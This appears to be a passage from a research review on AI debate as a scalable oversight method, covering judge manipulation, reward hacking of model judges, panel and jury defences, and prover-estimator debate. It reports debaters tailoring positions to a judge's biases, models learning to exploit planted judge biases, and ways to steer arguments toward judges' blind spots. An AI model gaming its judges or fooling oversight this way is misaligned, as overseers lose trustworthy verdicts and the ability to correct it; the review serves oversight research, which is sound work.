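In one part of the study, a model chose which side to defend after reading a description of the judge that the researchers had written to conflict with the model's belief. For example, a model that put duty above retribution read that the judge was vindictive and inclined to vigilante justice. The models often switched to the side the judge would favour, but rarely abandoned their own view without a description. Claude and Gemini switched more often without an opponent, while the two OpenAI models switched more often with one.

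These models had not been trained on debate verdicts, yet they already chose positions to suit the audience. The study cannot show whether this would have worked, because the actual judge was told to be objective and never played the character.

In the debates, all four models were more persuasive when they defended what they believed. Carro, Mester and colleagues take this as support for the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The judge's own opinions could also explain it. When both debaters spoke at the same time, the judge chose the same side of a given question in 84.5% of its verdicts on average, whoever was arguing. The researchers did not measure the judge's beliefs. But the debaters had largely similar moral priorities, and a judge with similar training may well have shared them, in which case a debater defending its own belief would also have been defending the judge's.

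GPT-5's ratings of the arguments fit this explanation. The researchers showed GPT-5 pairs of arguments by the same model on the same question, one for the model's belief and one against it. GPT-5 tended to rate the arguments against the belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported. The researchers suggest that defending a position one doesn't hold takes more effort and produces more elaborate arguments. GPT-5 may just like elaborate arguments, but its ratings give no sign that the models lost because they argued badly against their beliefs.

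The explanation for the true side's advantage in the hidden-story experiments is more reassuring, because the true side had more evidence to quote and would still have it if the debaters were stronger. But the believed side also had an advantage in the moral debates, where there was no text to quote and no right answer. Some of the true side's success on factual questions could have the same origin, because both the models and the judge usually believe the right answer.

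The advantage models had when arguing for the side they believed also did not clearly grow with skill. In debates where the models took turns, it was relatively small both for o3, the most persuasive model, and for Gemini, one of the two least persuasive. Four models are too few to establish a trend. A better test would use factual questions on which the debaters are confidently wrong and the judge has no opinion. If the true side still won, it would probably be because of the evidence. If the side the debaters believed won, debate would offer little protection against mistakes the debaters share.

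### If models judge their successors

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their model judge differs from a person supervising a superhuman system, but they also point out that a developer could naturally use the previous generation of models to judge the training of the next. Experiments with a frozen model judge would then test the kind of judge used in practice. A human judge's fatigue and loyalty would matter little in everyday training, and the main danger would be the exploits that debaters find against model judges. Debater and judge would also have similar architectures and training data, as they did in the experiment.

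This is a strong argument for studying model judges. A series in which each generation of debaters judges the next would also keep each judge only one generation behind its debaters. But weaknesses could pass from one generation to the next, because a model that learned to win with a certain kind of error may accept the same error as a judge. People would still have to decide whether the first judge was good enough and whether to trust the last model.

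The DeepMind experiment covers only one step, with a judge from the same generation as the debaters. A more direct test would run several steps, using each trained model to judge the next and checking every generation against known answers. It would show whether judges improve as fast as debaters, or whether small errors accumulate.

### Measuring what a lie would earn

Judge accuracy can mislead even when the judge is the right one to study. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) describes a hypothetical method in which an AI picks an answer and the judge always believes it. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet could choose which answer to defend on a sample of school mathematics problems, it chose the right one more than 90% of the time, so a judge who always believed it would have been just as accurate. But that accuracy would come entirely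 from the model's honesty, and the judge would do nothing to discourage the model from lying.

They propose measuring the agent score difference (ASD) instead. It compares what an AI earns by defending the true answer with what it earns by defending the false one:

ASD = log *p*(true) − log *p*(false)

Here *p*(true) is the probability that the judge gives the true answer after the AI has argued for it, and *p*(false) is the probability that the judge gives the false answer after the AI has argued for that. The two need not add up to 1, because they come from separate runs. If they are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference between their natural logarithms is about 0.29. For the judge who believes everything, both probabilities are 1 and the difference is zero, so arguing for the false answer works as well as arguing for the true one.

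When two copies of a model debate and speak at the same time, the two runs produce the same transcript. The measure then depends only on how strongly the judge believes the true answer, so judge accuracy is a fair substitute for it. Accuracy is no longer a fair substitute in consultancy or when a debater chooses its own side.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 school mathematics problems. GPT-4o-mini judged arguments from stronger models, some of which had a calculator. The researchers reported the results using squared errors instead of logarithms. By their formula, the score is then twice the difference between the two probabilities, so its maximum is 2.

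| Method | Agent score difference |
|---|---|
| Judge decides alone | 1.24 |
| Judge reads one argument | 1.23 |
| Consultancy, with questions from the judge | 0.28 to 0.37 |
| Debate | 1.37 to 1.42 |

Debate rewarded honesty most, though only slightly more than having the judge decide alone. Because consultancy did poorly, the researchers conclude that talking with an AI makes a judge especially easy to manipulate. But the consultants also had different instructions, which told them that it did not matter whether their arguments were correct, and this may explain part of the poor result.

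They also found that debaters with higher average scores had larger score differences, and suggest that debate will therefore keep rewarding honesty as models improve. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because when copies of a model debate at the same time, the average score and the score difference both depend on the judge's probability for the true answer. They rise together as long as the judge leans towards the truth, so the correlation doesn't show that skill in persuasion, measured separately, helps the truth.

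An average score can also hide the cases that matter most. In the earlier invented example, the false side could exploit a prejudice on ten questions out of 100. Treating the judge's win rates in that example as probabilities gives a squared-error score of about 1.37 on 90 questions and −1.37 on the other ten. The average of 1.09 looks good, but a debater that knows which ten questions are affected would do better by lying on them. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues therefore suggest that future studies look at the worst scores.

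The measure shares a weakness with most debate experiments. The researchers produce dishonesty by telling a model which answer to defend, so they must assume that today's models can imitate a dishonest debater reasonably well.

### People as stand-ins for stronger debaters

In 2019, AI systems could not hold a real debate in natural language, so Irving and Askell proposed that people play the debaters. They wanted to find out whether the winning strategy for a given task and judge is honest. If debaters were picked at random, honesty might win only because none of them had practised lying, so Irving and Askell suggested letting debaters practise against each other and keeping those who won most often. Even then, there could be a better dishonest strategy that nobody had found.

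Irving and Askell also wanted tasks where the judge can detect a lie only from the arguments, which is difficult to arrange with people. In their game about a hidden photograph, for example, a judge could ask each debater to name as many details as possible in 15 seconds. A person who is lying will struggle to invent details that fast, but an AI system might not. Experts in a subject may know enough to debate it but have little practice at building a consistent falsehood. These flaws all help the honest side, and Irving and Askell's main worry was that experiments would make debate look safer than it is.

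In one of their informal trials, two people debated a question in theoretical computer science, and the judge believed the liar after misunderstanding the question. The honest debater didn't know what the judge was thinking and so never corrected the mistake. In a second debate, on quantum computing, judges could ask questions throughout, and all of them identified the honest side. Two debates on different topics cannot establish that letting judges ask questions helped, but the first illustrates how a liar can benefit from an accidental misunderstanding.

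Irving and Askell suspect that debate helps judges above some threshold of ability and makes those below it worse. They call this an intuition and note that the threshold could differ from question to question. If they are right, a series of good results does not show how close the judge is to the threshold.

Irving and Askell consider a failed experiment more informative than a successful one because they expect the problem to get harder as AI systems improve. The history of debate experiments supports this only in part. Debate with GPT-4 as debater gave human judges no benefit in 2023, and stronger debaters did better a year later. A failure is a much stronger warning about more capable debaters if the judge fell for a bad argument than if the honest side argued poorly. Irving and Askell also expect comparisons between forms of debate to carry over to advanced AI better than any particular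 accuracy figure.

AI systems can now out-persuade champion debaters, so people are no longer the best available substitutes for strong debaters. They remain indispensable as judges.

### Experiments that would help

One useful experiment is to plant a known bias in a judge and see whether a model learns to exploit it during training. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, did this with a single model and no opponent. They trained a small Qwen model on a judge's ordinary score plus a bonus for one irrelevant feature: certain words, a phrase of blessing, self-praise or a particular format. They tested each feature on two tasks, following instructions and answering health questions.

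The model learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight combinations, after between 68 and 478 training steps. It learned faster when the favoured feature already tended to appear in good answers. On the instruction task, it began exploiting the favoured words, which were slightly more common in successful answers, at step 116. It took until step 478 to exploit self-praise, which was more common in unsuccessful answers. In a debate, the most natural-looking biases would therefore be the first to cause trouble. The researchers suspect that the features in the two remaining cases were too rare and that longer training might have found them, so a short run without hacking is weak evidence that a longer run would also be free of it.

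The damage was also easy to miss. On an instruction-following test, the model that had learned to praise itself scored 23.7, compared with 33.3 for a model trained without the bonus. But on Arena-Hard, where another model is the judge, the self-praising model scored slightly higher (10.5 against 8.5).

A planted bias is simpler than a natural one, and Lyu and colleagues note that such studies do not show which of a real judge's flaws a model will exploit. But planting a bias would suit debate experiments well, because researchers would know exactly what the honest debater needed to expose. They could see whether that debater warns the judge, whether the judge listens, and whether both debaters end up exploiting the bias.

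Researchers have only partly tested what happens when debaters know their judge. The 2025 study gave debaters a description that did not match the actual judge. In the opinion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, tailoring arguments to the listener made them only slightly more persuasive, but the persuader had no opponent and the questions had no right answer. A fuller test would measure a judge's beliefs and habits, give both debaters that profile, and use questions with known answers. If the profile helped the false side more than the true side, the judge's accuracy would fall even though both sides had become more persuasive.

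The closest experiment to manipulation by much stronger debaters would be to train debaters to persuade, then test them on new human judges using questions with known answers. Two studies have each done part of this. Wen and colleagues showed people the outputs of models trained for approval, but without an opposing debater. Khan and colleagues showed people real debates, but only selected the arguments instead of training the debaters. Combining the two would show whether an opponent protects people from tactics that emerge in training.

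Researchers can also plot accuracy against the amount of training and look for a peak, after which more persuasion lowers accuracy. The DeepMind team found a peak without a critic, but the curve was much more stable with a critic. Wang, who used no critic, found no clear peak on held-out problems because accuracy never rose noticeably.

Such curves need careful measurement. In 11 of 12 pairings in Wang's experiment, accuracy on training problems rose at first and then fell, which looks like a peak. He examined four of these pairings and found that the models had mostly become more consistent in giving answers they already preferred. In one, randomly sampled answers became more accurate by 23 percentage points, but the model's first-choice answers improved by only 3.5, which could be chance. Even a real peak describes only one debater and one judge. To learn about stronger debaters, researchers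 would have to repeat the measurement at several capability gaps and see whether the peak comes earlier as the gap widens.

In the Alignment Project, UK AISI asks whether more time, discussion or a chance to question the AI makes people better judges. It notes that non-experts can judge a human expert's trustworthiness from signs such as tone and confidence, and asks whether AI models give similar signals. It also wants someone to test cross-examination, the rule that lets a debater question a copy of its opponent. Human debaters can only approximate this, because nobody can copy a person's state of mind from earlier in the debate, so AI debaters are better suited to the experiment.

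It also proposes making small changes to a debate and seeing how much the human verdict changes. Methods such as debate assume that the verdict will change little. If an innocent rewording often reverses the verdict, debaters trained to win could learn to find the rewordings that favour them, without making any false claims.

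## Defences against manipulation of the judge

The opposing debater is the first protection against manipulation, but this protection fails when the opponent cannot explain a tactic or the judge does not act on a warning. Most other defences either limit what the debaters may say or change who judges. A few restructure the debate so that a judge's mistake, or a flaw that nobody can find, does less damage.

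### Limits on what debaters may say

A word limit mainly protects the judge from flooding, where a debater makes more claims than anyone can check. Word limits kept the DeepMind critic from winning almost every debate. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) supports limits indirectly. It tested, without debate, how well a panel of language models judged whether texts were faithful to their sources. The panel's verdicts became less reliable as the texts grew longer and their wording less predictable. Adding judges may therefore not make up for a lack of word limits, although longer texts may simply be harder to assess.

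A word limit does more harm when a good explanation needs more room. Elasky and colleagues found that most of the benefit of debate came from the critic's first message, though they caution that rebuttals might still be useful in training. Their tasks also suit short criticism, because one input on which a program fails is enough to refute it. Refuting a misleading summary of ten studies takes longer, so a critic with 150 words would have to skip part of the explanation or make a simpler, less accurate objection.

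Limiting the number of claims would target flooding more directly and leave room to explain each claim. But debaters could pack several assertions into one sentence, and someone would have to decide where one claim ends and the next begins.

Verified quotations, as in the experiments by Khan and colleagues, stop a debater from inventing evidence but not from quoting out of context. They also require a text that both sides accept as the authority, and most difficult questions have no such text.

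In the DeepMind mathematics experiment, Kenton and colleagues told the judge to mark a solution wrong if it relied on an advanced theorem or a published paper without proving the result, because the solver might invent citations. Solutions could use standard undergraduate results without proof, and the judge decided which results were standard. The rule keeps invented results from persuading the judge, but the judge must also reject a correct solution that cites a real advanced theorem without including its long proof.

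Fixed formats make arguments easier to check piece by piece, but the same researchers' requirement for short numbered steps did not prevent hacking. Checking steps one at a time can also miss problems, as *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) illustrates. The study is about detecting solutions to science problems that reach the right answer by a shortcut, such as bisection. Bisection closes in on a number by repeatedly halving an interval, which avoids the analysis the problem was meant to test, yet every step can be correct. Only about 42% of the solutions that a step checker flagged for shortcuts contained one. A debater could similarly take only valid steps but answer a slightly different question from the one the judge has to decide.

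Rules against persuasive language would probably achieve little. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 models as judges of answers presented with and without an explanation. On average, a plain explanation lowered the rate at which they rejected wrong answers by 12.7 percentage points, and a deliberately persuasive one lowered it by 12.5. Judges accepted 36% to 39% of the answers they had called "definitely incorrect" when a plausible explanation was added, compared with 10% when the added text didn't support the answer. The harm came from plausibility, which rules cannot ban without also banning honest explanations. The experiment had no opposing debater, so it doesn't show how much of the effect a good reply would undo.

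### Replacing, retraining and warning the judge

An exploit that works on only one judge is useless against the others, so developers could rotate several judges during training. Suppose there are five judges, each of which normally accepts 30% of wrong answers. One trick raises this to 90% for the first judge and has no effect on the others. Another raises it to 50% for all five. A debater that always faces the first judge gains 60 percentage points from the first trick and 20 from the second. If each debate is assigned a judge at random, the first trick gains only 12 points on average, while the second still gains 20.

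Rotating judges makes exploits specific to one judge less useful, but it also directs training towards weaknesses that the judges share. Rotation works only if the debater cannot tell which judge it faces. If a judge asks questions during the debate, their style may reveal which judge it is, and the debater could then learn a separate trick for each one.

None of the training experiments described so far rotated judges, so the evidence about rotation is indirect. Wang's test is encouraging, because answers that had fooled the weakest Qwen judge rarely fooled a Llama judge. Zhou's results are less encouraging, because much of what his model had learned also worked on judges from other developers.

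Retraining corrects the existing judge with examples of debates it got wrong. The correction has to come quickly, because some of Wang's models learned to hack their judges in only a few dozen training steps.

Each correction also requires someone to know which verdicts were wrong, and a debater may use different tricks on questions that have no answer key. People could instead label tactics such as invented quotations, which they can do without knowing the answer, but this works only for tactics they notice. If most of the deceptive arguments in its training examples sound confident, the judge may also start rejecting correct answers that sound confident.

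An easier option is to warn the judge. The DeepMind judge had instructions to ignore persuasive language, but the solver still hacked it. People also seem to have difficulty noticing what has influenced them. Liu and colleagues examined 194 written explanations from judges who had read a detective-story debate with a planted bias. Only 13 mentioned a bias, 19 mentioned some other flaw in the reasoning, and 162 mentioned neither.

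Judges who based their verdict on contradictions in the debate did better. They chose the biased debater in two of eight cases, compared with 119 of 188 for the other judges. When the researchers asked afterwards which debater was biased, these judges answered correctly in four of the eight cases, compared with 55 of 188 for the others. But eight cases are very few, and because these judges had chosen the approach themselves, they may have been more careful readers. An experiment that randomly assigned some judges to look for contradictions would show whether the approach helps.

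### When a panel corrects errors

A panel of judges can outvote a member who makes a mistake. If three judges are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right 34.3% of the time (0.7³) and exactly two are right 44.1% of the time (3 × 0.7² × 0.3), so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. If the three always err together, the majority is right 70% of the time, the same as a single judge.

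By Condorcet's jury theorem, the accuracy of a majority vote among independent judges approaches 100% as the panel grows if every judge is right more than half the time, but approaches zero if every judge is right less than half the time. For example, if each judge is right 40% of the time, the majority is right 35% of the time on a panel of three and 29% of the time on a panel of seven.

Real judges may fall under both halves of the theorem, because they can be reliable on most questions and share a prejudice on a few. Suppose each judge is right 85% of the time on 80 questions and 10% of the time on 20 others, where all of them have the same prejudice. Each judge's average is still 70%. If their errors are otherwise independent, majority voting has the following effects:

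| Situation | One judge | Three judges | Seven judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors on all questions | 70% | 78% | 87% |
| Judges always err together | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Shared prejudice on 20 of 100 questions | 70% | 76% | 79% |
| Accuracy on those 20 questions alone | 10% | 3% | 0.3% |

In the third row, the panel's overall accuracy improves with size, but on the 20 affected questions a lie succeeds 97% of the time with three judges and 90% with one. A debater that can recognise those questions has more reason to lie on them when facing a panel than when facing a single judge.

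Researchers can estimate the benefit of a panel from the correlation between its members' errors. According to *SLMJury* (2026), if *K* judges each err with probability *ε* and the average correlation between two judges' errors is *ρ*, the variance of the panel's error is proportional to

*ε*(1 − *ε*)[1 + (*K* − 1)*ρ*] / *K*

When *ρ* is zero, the variance is inversely proportional to the number of judges, but when *ρ* is 0.5, even a very large panel has no less variance than two independent judges. In the study's test of judging whether answers were right, the strongest judges shared most of their mistakes. The best single model was 89.55% accurate, and the best of the ten possible panels of three drawn from the five best models reached 89.61%.

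Training debaters against a panel could raise the correlation further. With three judges, a trick usually has to fool two of them to change the verdict, so training on the majority's verdict favours tricks that work on several judges at once. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* suggests that such tricks are easy to find, since a plausible explanation made 12 of its 14 judges less likely to reject wrong answers. The other two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, became more likely to reject them, so they might be useful members of a panel.

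Panels help when judges differ in strictness. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, three models checked the same 300 solutions for shortcuts. GPT-5.2 flagged 46.4%, Gemini 26.4% and Claude 25.8%, and Gemini and Claude mostly agreed with each other. A majority vote kept GPT-5.2, the strictest judge, from deciding the result, but it could not help with problems that were too hard for the judges, who tended to miss the shortcuts in them.

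When a panel decides by majority vote, one manipulated judge does less damage if the panel is larger. Suppose a debater has a trick that always makes one of three judges wrong, and the other two are each independently right 70% of the time. The majority is then right only when both of them are, which is 49% of the time. In a panel of seven with one such judge and six who are each independently right 70% of the time, the majority is right 74% of the time.

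Numerical scores are more fragile than votes. *RoPoLL* shows that a single corrupted judge can shift a plain average by any amount. If four judges give scores of 3, 3, 4 and 4 and a hacked judge gives 40, the average is 10.8, but the median is still 4. *RoPoLL* proposes a robust average that tolerates corruption in up to half of the panel. This protects against exploits that work on a minority of judges, but if most of the panel shares a bias, the robust average will follow it.

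*When Consensus Acquits*, a study of courts and committees by the political scientist Torun Dewan, considers the case where someone can force a panel to agree. The best defence is then to treat unanimity as a sign of capture and refuse to convict on it. The study distinguishes this from packing a panel while allowing some members to dissent, which requires a different defence.

Unanimous verdicts can be less reliable than split ones if a debater can manipulate all the judges at once. With three independent judges who are each right 70% of the time, a unanimous verdict is right 93% of the time and a split verdict 70%. If a debater has a trick that makes all three judges wrong on 20% of questions, a unanimous verdict is right only 55% of the time. A split verdict is still right 70% of the time, because the trick never produces one. A developer who kept only the unanimous verdicts for training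 would therefore keep every case in which the trick worked.

### Juries in debates that narrow to one question

Voudouris, Witte and Akata apply the theory of juries to debate in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026). A recursive debate breaks a question into smaller ones, and the judge decides only the last of them. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, they show that a judge's systematic errors could let a dishonest debater win, and they argue on theoretical grounds that diverse juries could reduce this risk. They also call urgently for other solutions.

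In a February 2026 talk, *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at UK AISI, explained that debaters can manipulate a judge by steering the argument towards the judge's blind spots. As a partial remedy, he proposed a jury of people, which helps when the jurors' errors are relatively uncorrelated. When jurors share a bias, combining their votes can amplify the error.

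A judge's average accuracy is a poor guide to its reliability when a debater can steer the argument. Suppose a jury is wrong on one in 100 small questions. If a debater can lead the argument to any of 200 such questions, and the errors are spread independently among them, there is an 87% chance that the jury is wrong on at least one. Voudouris and his co-authors consider it crucial to test this worst case over every claim a debater could reach. Carro and colleagues found in their jury experiments that mixed panels benefited from discussion and identical ones did not, but the claims were assigned in advance, so the experiments measured the average case.

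Voudouris et al. leave open how to use jurors' confidence, how diverse a jury must be, whether jurors should deliberate, and whether to combine people with AI models. Deliberation could make the members of a diverse jury less independent, because one persuasive juror can spread a mistake to the others. Diversity is also hard to define before the debaters have found the judges' weaknesses. For example, people from different countries and professions may all trust a long list of claims.

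### Allowing for human errors in unknown places

Designers could write the debate rules on the assumption that the judge is wrong on some questions, instead of trying to improve the judge. Irving (2025) explores this approach in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. He represents the human judge as an oracle *H*, a function that takes a question and returns a probability distribution over answers. It returns a distribution because the same person might answer differently on another occasion.

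A procedure *M* would answer a hard question by breaking it into a tree of smaller questions and asking a person, *H*, the smallest ones. Carrying out the whole procedure with a real, fallible person, written *M*(*H*), would be impractical, so debaters argue about what its result would be and *H* answers only a few of the questions. Even a perfect debate is therefore only as good as *M*(*H*), and the debate's result is safe only if *M* is designed to withstand *H*'s errors.

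Random errors are easier to handle than systematic ones, because *M* can ask *H* the same question several times. If *H* is systematically wrong, *M* has to ask different questions that avoid the error. For example, if a judge trusts every study from a famous laboratory, *M* could ask about the study's methods without naming the laboratory. But this requires knowing about the bias, and Irving wants a protocol that also works when nobody knows where the errors are.

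One debate protocol assumes only that the human judge, *H*, is wrong on at most a share ε of questions drawn from a distribution μ. Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob that it is false. Bob may mark questions on which he rejects the human's answer, as long as they make up at most a share ε of μ. If a marked question comes up, he can replace the human's answer with any other.

Suppose μ covers 10,000 equally likely questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can reject up to 100 answers. If people are wrong on 100 of the questions and an honest Bob knows which ones, he can correct them all, so a dishonest Alice can no longer win by exploiting those errors. But a dishonest Bob can reject 100 correct answers. Alice can then win with a true statement only if her argument still holds whichever 100 answers he rejects, which rules out any argument that depends on a single answer.

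The protocol remains safe when *H* is wrong on a small share of questions, in the sense that, with unlimited debaters, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that is robust to that share of errors. Manipulation that works only in a few places no longer helps a debater win, but some true statements become impossible to defend.

Wei Dai, a commenter on the post, asked how anyone would choose ε. Researchers cannot measure how often people are wrong on questions whose answers nobody knows. If they set ε too low, people will make more errors than Bob can correct, but if they set it too high, Bob can block almost anything.

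Wei Dai also doubted that many questions have an argument robust enough to survive. He imagined replacing the human with an oracle that can determine whether any computer program will eventually stop. If the debate is about one program, only a tiny fraction of the oracle's answers are relevant. Bob could reject all of those, so Alice could win only if she could prove her claim without the oracle. The same would happen in the invented example if only 60 of the 10,000 questions concerned the disputed topic.

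Irving replied with two ways to choose ε. If researchers know μ, and a team of experts with more time can give better answers, they could compare those answers with ordinary ones to estimate roughly how large ε needs to be. Alternatively, developers could raise ε until the system stops making progress on useful tasks, then lower it slightly. Irving conceded that this second method "isn't amazing". It sets ε close to the largest value that still lets the system make progress, which may be smaller than the true error rate.

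The choice of μ is just as difficult. If μ represents the questions people normally receive, debaters can concentrate on unusual ones, and a judge who is wrong on 1% of ordinary questions could be wrong on nearly every question the debaters ask. If μ instead represents the questions that trained debaters ask, developers can observe it directly, but people are much less likely to be right on 99% of those questions, because they were chosen by debaters who benefit from mistakes.

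In practice, Bob also cannot list the rejected answers for every possible question, so Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate and asking it about each question as it arises. Resetting Cliff every time keeps his rejections consistent, and testing him on questions drawn from μ shows whether he rejects too often. But Cliff would have to work out a great deal in advance, and Irving does not yet know how to build up Cliff's judgements during the debate. It is also unclear what the protocol guarantees when the debaters have limited computing power.

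Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, argued for a more complex theory of human error. Tiredness may produce mostly random mistakes, whereas manipulation may produce mistakes in a predictable direction. Irving's model could include manipulation by treating each wording of a question as a separate question, but the debaters would then have an enormous number of wordings to choose from. An error rate measured on neutral wording would be a poor guide to the error rate on the wordings they chose.

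### Prover-estimator debate

Prover-estimator debate addresses obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither side can find. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) require the opponent to give good probabilities instead of locating the flaw.

One debater, the prover, breaks a claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, says how likely each is to be true. The prover then picks a subclaim for which it thinks the estimator's probability is wrong, says whether that probability is too high or too low, and breaks the subclaim down further. This continues until a claim is simple enough for a person to check.

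In Barnes and Christiano's example, a dishonest prover would claim that RSA-2048 has no prime factors below some number X and none above it. An estimator that cannot tell which claim is false can give each a probability of 50%. To gain anything, the prover must then say which probability is too low. If it does not know the factors, it will be right only about half of the time, so it can no longer benefit from hiding the flaw.

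The protocol works for an honest prover only if the argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of subclaims do not greatly change the probability of the main claim. A chain of 100 independent steps, all of which must be true, is unstable. If the estimator gives each step a probability of 99.9%, the conclusion's probability is 90%. If it gives each step 99%, the conclusion's probability is only 37%, and the prover would need many checks to show that the 99% estimates are wrong. An argument with several separate lines of support would be more stable.

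According to Holland and colleagues' summary of the result by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, an honest debater can win with computing resources comparable to a dishonest opponent's when stability holds. If stability fails, a true claim may lose, which makes the debate less useful. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that an honest estimator can still beat any incorrect argument in that case, so the protocol remains safe in that sense.

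The guarantee depends on the human judge evaluating the final claim correctly. The judge has little to read, so debaters have less room to flood them with material or appeal to their emotions. But the prover writes the subclaims and chooses which one to pursue. If people reliably accept a certain kind of false claim, the prover can lead the debate to one, say that the estimator's probability is too low, and win when the judge agrees. An estimator trained on those verdicts would learn to predict the judge's mistake, so its probabilities would be well calibrated to the judge's verdicts but too high for false claims of this kind.

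In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) describe what they believe is the first complete test of the protocol with trained language models, using reading questions from QuALITY. The prover and the estimator began as copies of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash stood in for the person who checks the final claim, with a majority vote over several checks.

The researchers trained the estimator after every batch of debates to reduce its Brier score, the squared difference between its probability and the truth as the checking models judged it. They updated the prover after every fifth batch, rewarding it for exposing bad probabilities and reaching correct answers. Neither clearly improved in up to 100 rounds. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover's average reward stayed mostly negative, and the prover barely changed from the original model.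 Versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters had similar problems, and training the larger one for 120 rounds took four days.

The difficulties were basic. In one transcript, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level, even though it could read the passage.

Guan and Hou conclude that agents may not be able to learn a theoretically good strategy with current training methods, but they do not think their results refute the protocol. They say that small models alone do not explain the failure, but acknowledge that small models, shallow debates and unreliable rewards probably contributed. They say that the agents learned either to exploit the estimator's weaknesses or to produce uninformative debates. The second description fits the data better, because a prover that hardly changed can't have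 learned much about exploiting the estimator.

The experiment also provides little evidence about manipulation. It included no deliberately obfuscated arguments, and the checking models were far more capable than the debaters, the reverse of the situation debate is meant for. Guan and Hou recommend first making the final checks reliable and training the estimator separately, and testing obfuscation only after ordinary learning works.

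### Where a safety case depends on the judge

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what such an argument would need if developers had trained the system through debate. UK AISI's summary lists four ingredients besides continued training: debate itself, guarantees about exploration, a solution to obfuscated arguments and good human input.

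Together, the four ingredients are supposed to provide outer alignment, meaning that training rewards the behaviour developers want. Continued training during deployment is then supposed to make the system behave that way well enough in low-stakes settings, where no single mistake is disastrous. Judges' resistance to manipulation falls under good human input. Irving notes that this safety case and a research agenda from Anthropic both identify systematic human error as a weak point of debate.

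The other ingredients cannot make up for poor human input, and one of them, exploration guarantees, could make its effects worse. These guarantees are meant to ensure that training has not missed important strategies, which helps an honest debater find the best refutation when the judge is sound. But if the judge has an exploitable prejudice, a more thorough search is also more likely to find it.

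Developers could use the same kind of search to look for weaknesses before relying on the judge. *Can we trust the judge?* reports that Buhl and colleagues suggest keeping one debater fixed while training the other against it to uncover flaws in its answers that a human judge might miss. The post proposes adding methods from cognitive science to such tests. A good model of the judge's biases would help developers choose which errors to correct first, but it would be just as useful to a debater trying to exploit them.

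A safety case that showed only that the answers were honest would also fail to rule out the influence that Holland and colleagues describe, in which a debater shapes the judge's other beliefs by choosing which true claims to make.

Continued training also depends on the judge, because it can correct an unusual mistake after deployment only if the judge recognises it. A judge with a systematic bias will approve the mistake again, and training will reinforce it. Restricting the system to low-stakes settings limits the damage from each error while developers look for the problem, but it does not protect against manipulation that persuades someone to remove the restriction, which might need to succeed only once. UK AISI's research agenda describes all current debate protocols, including prover-estimator debate, as insufficient in at least some way.
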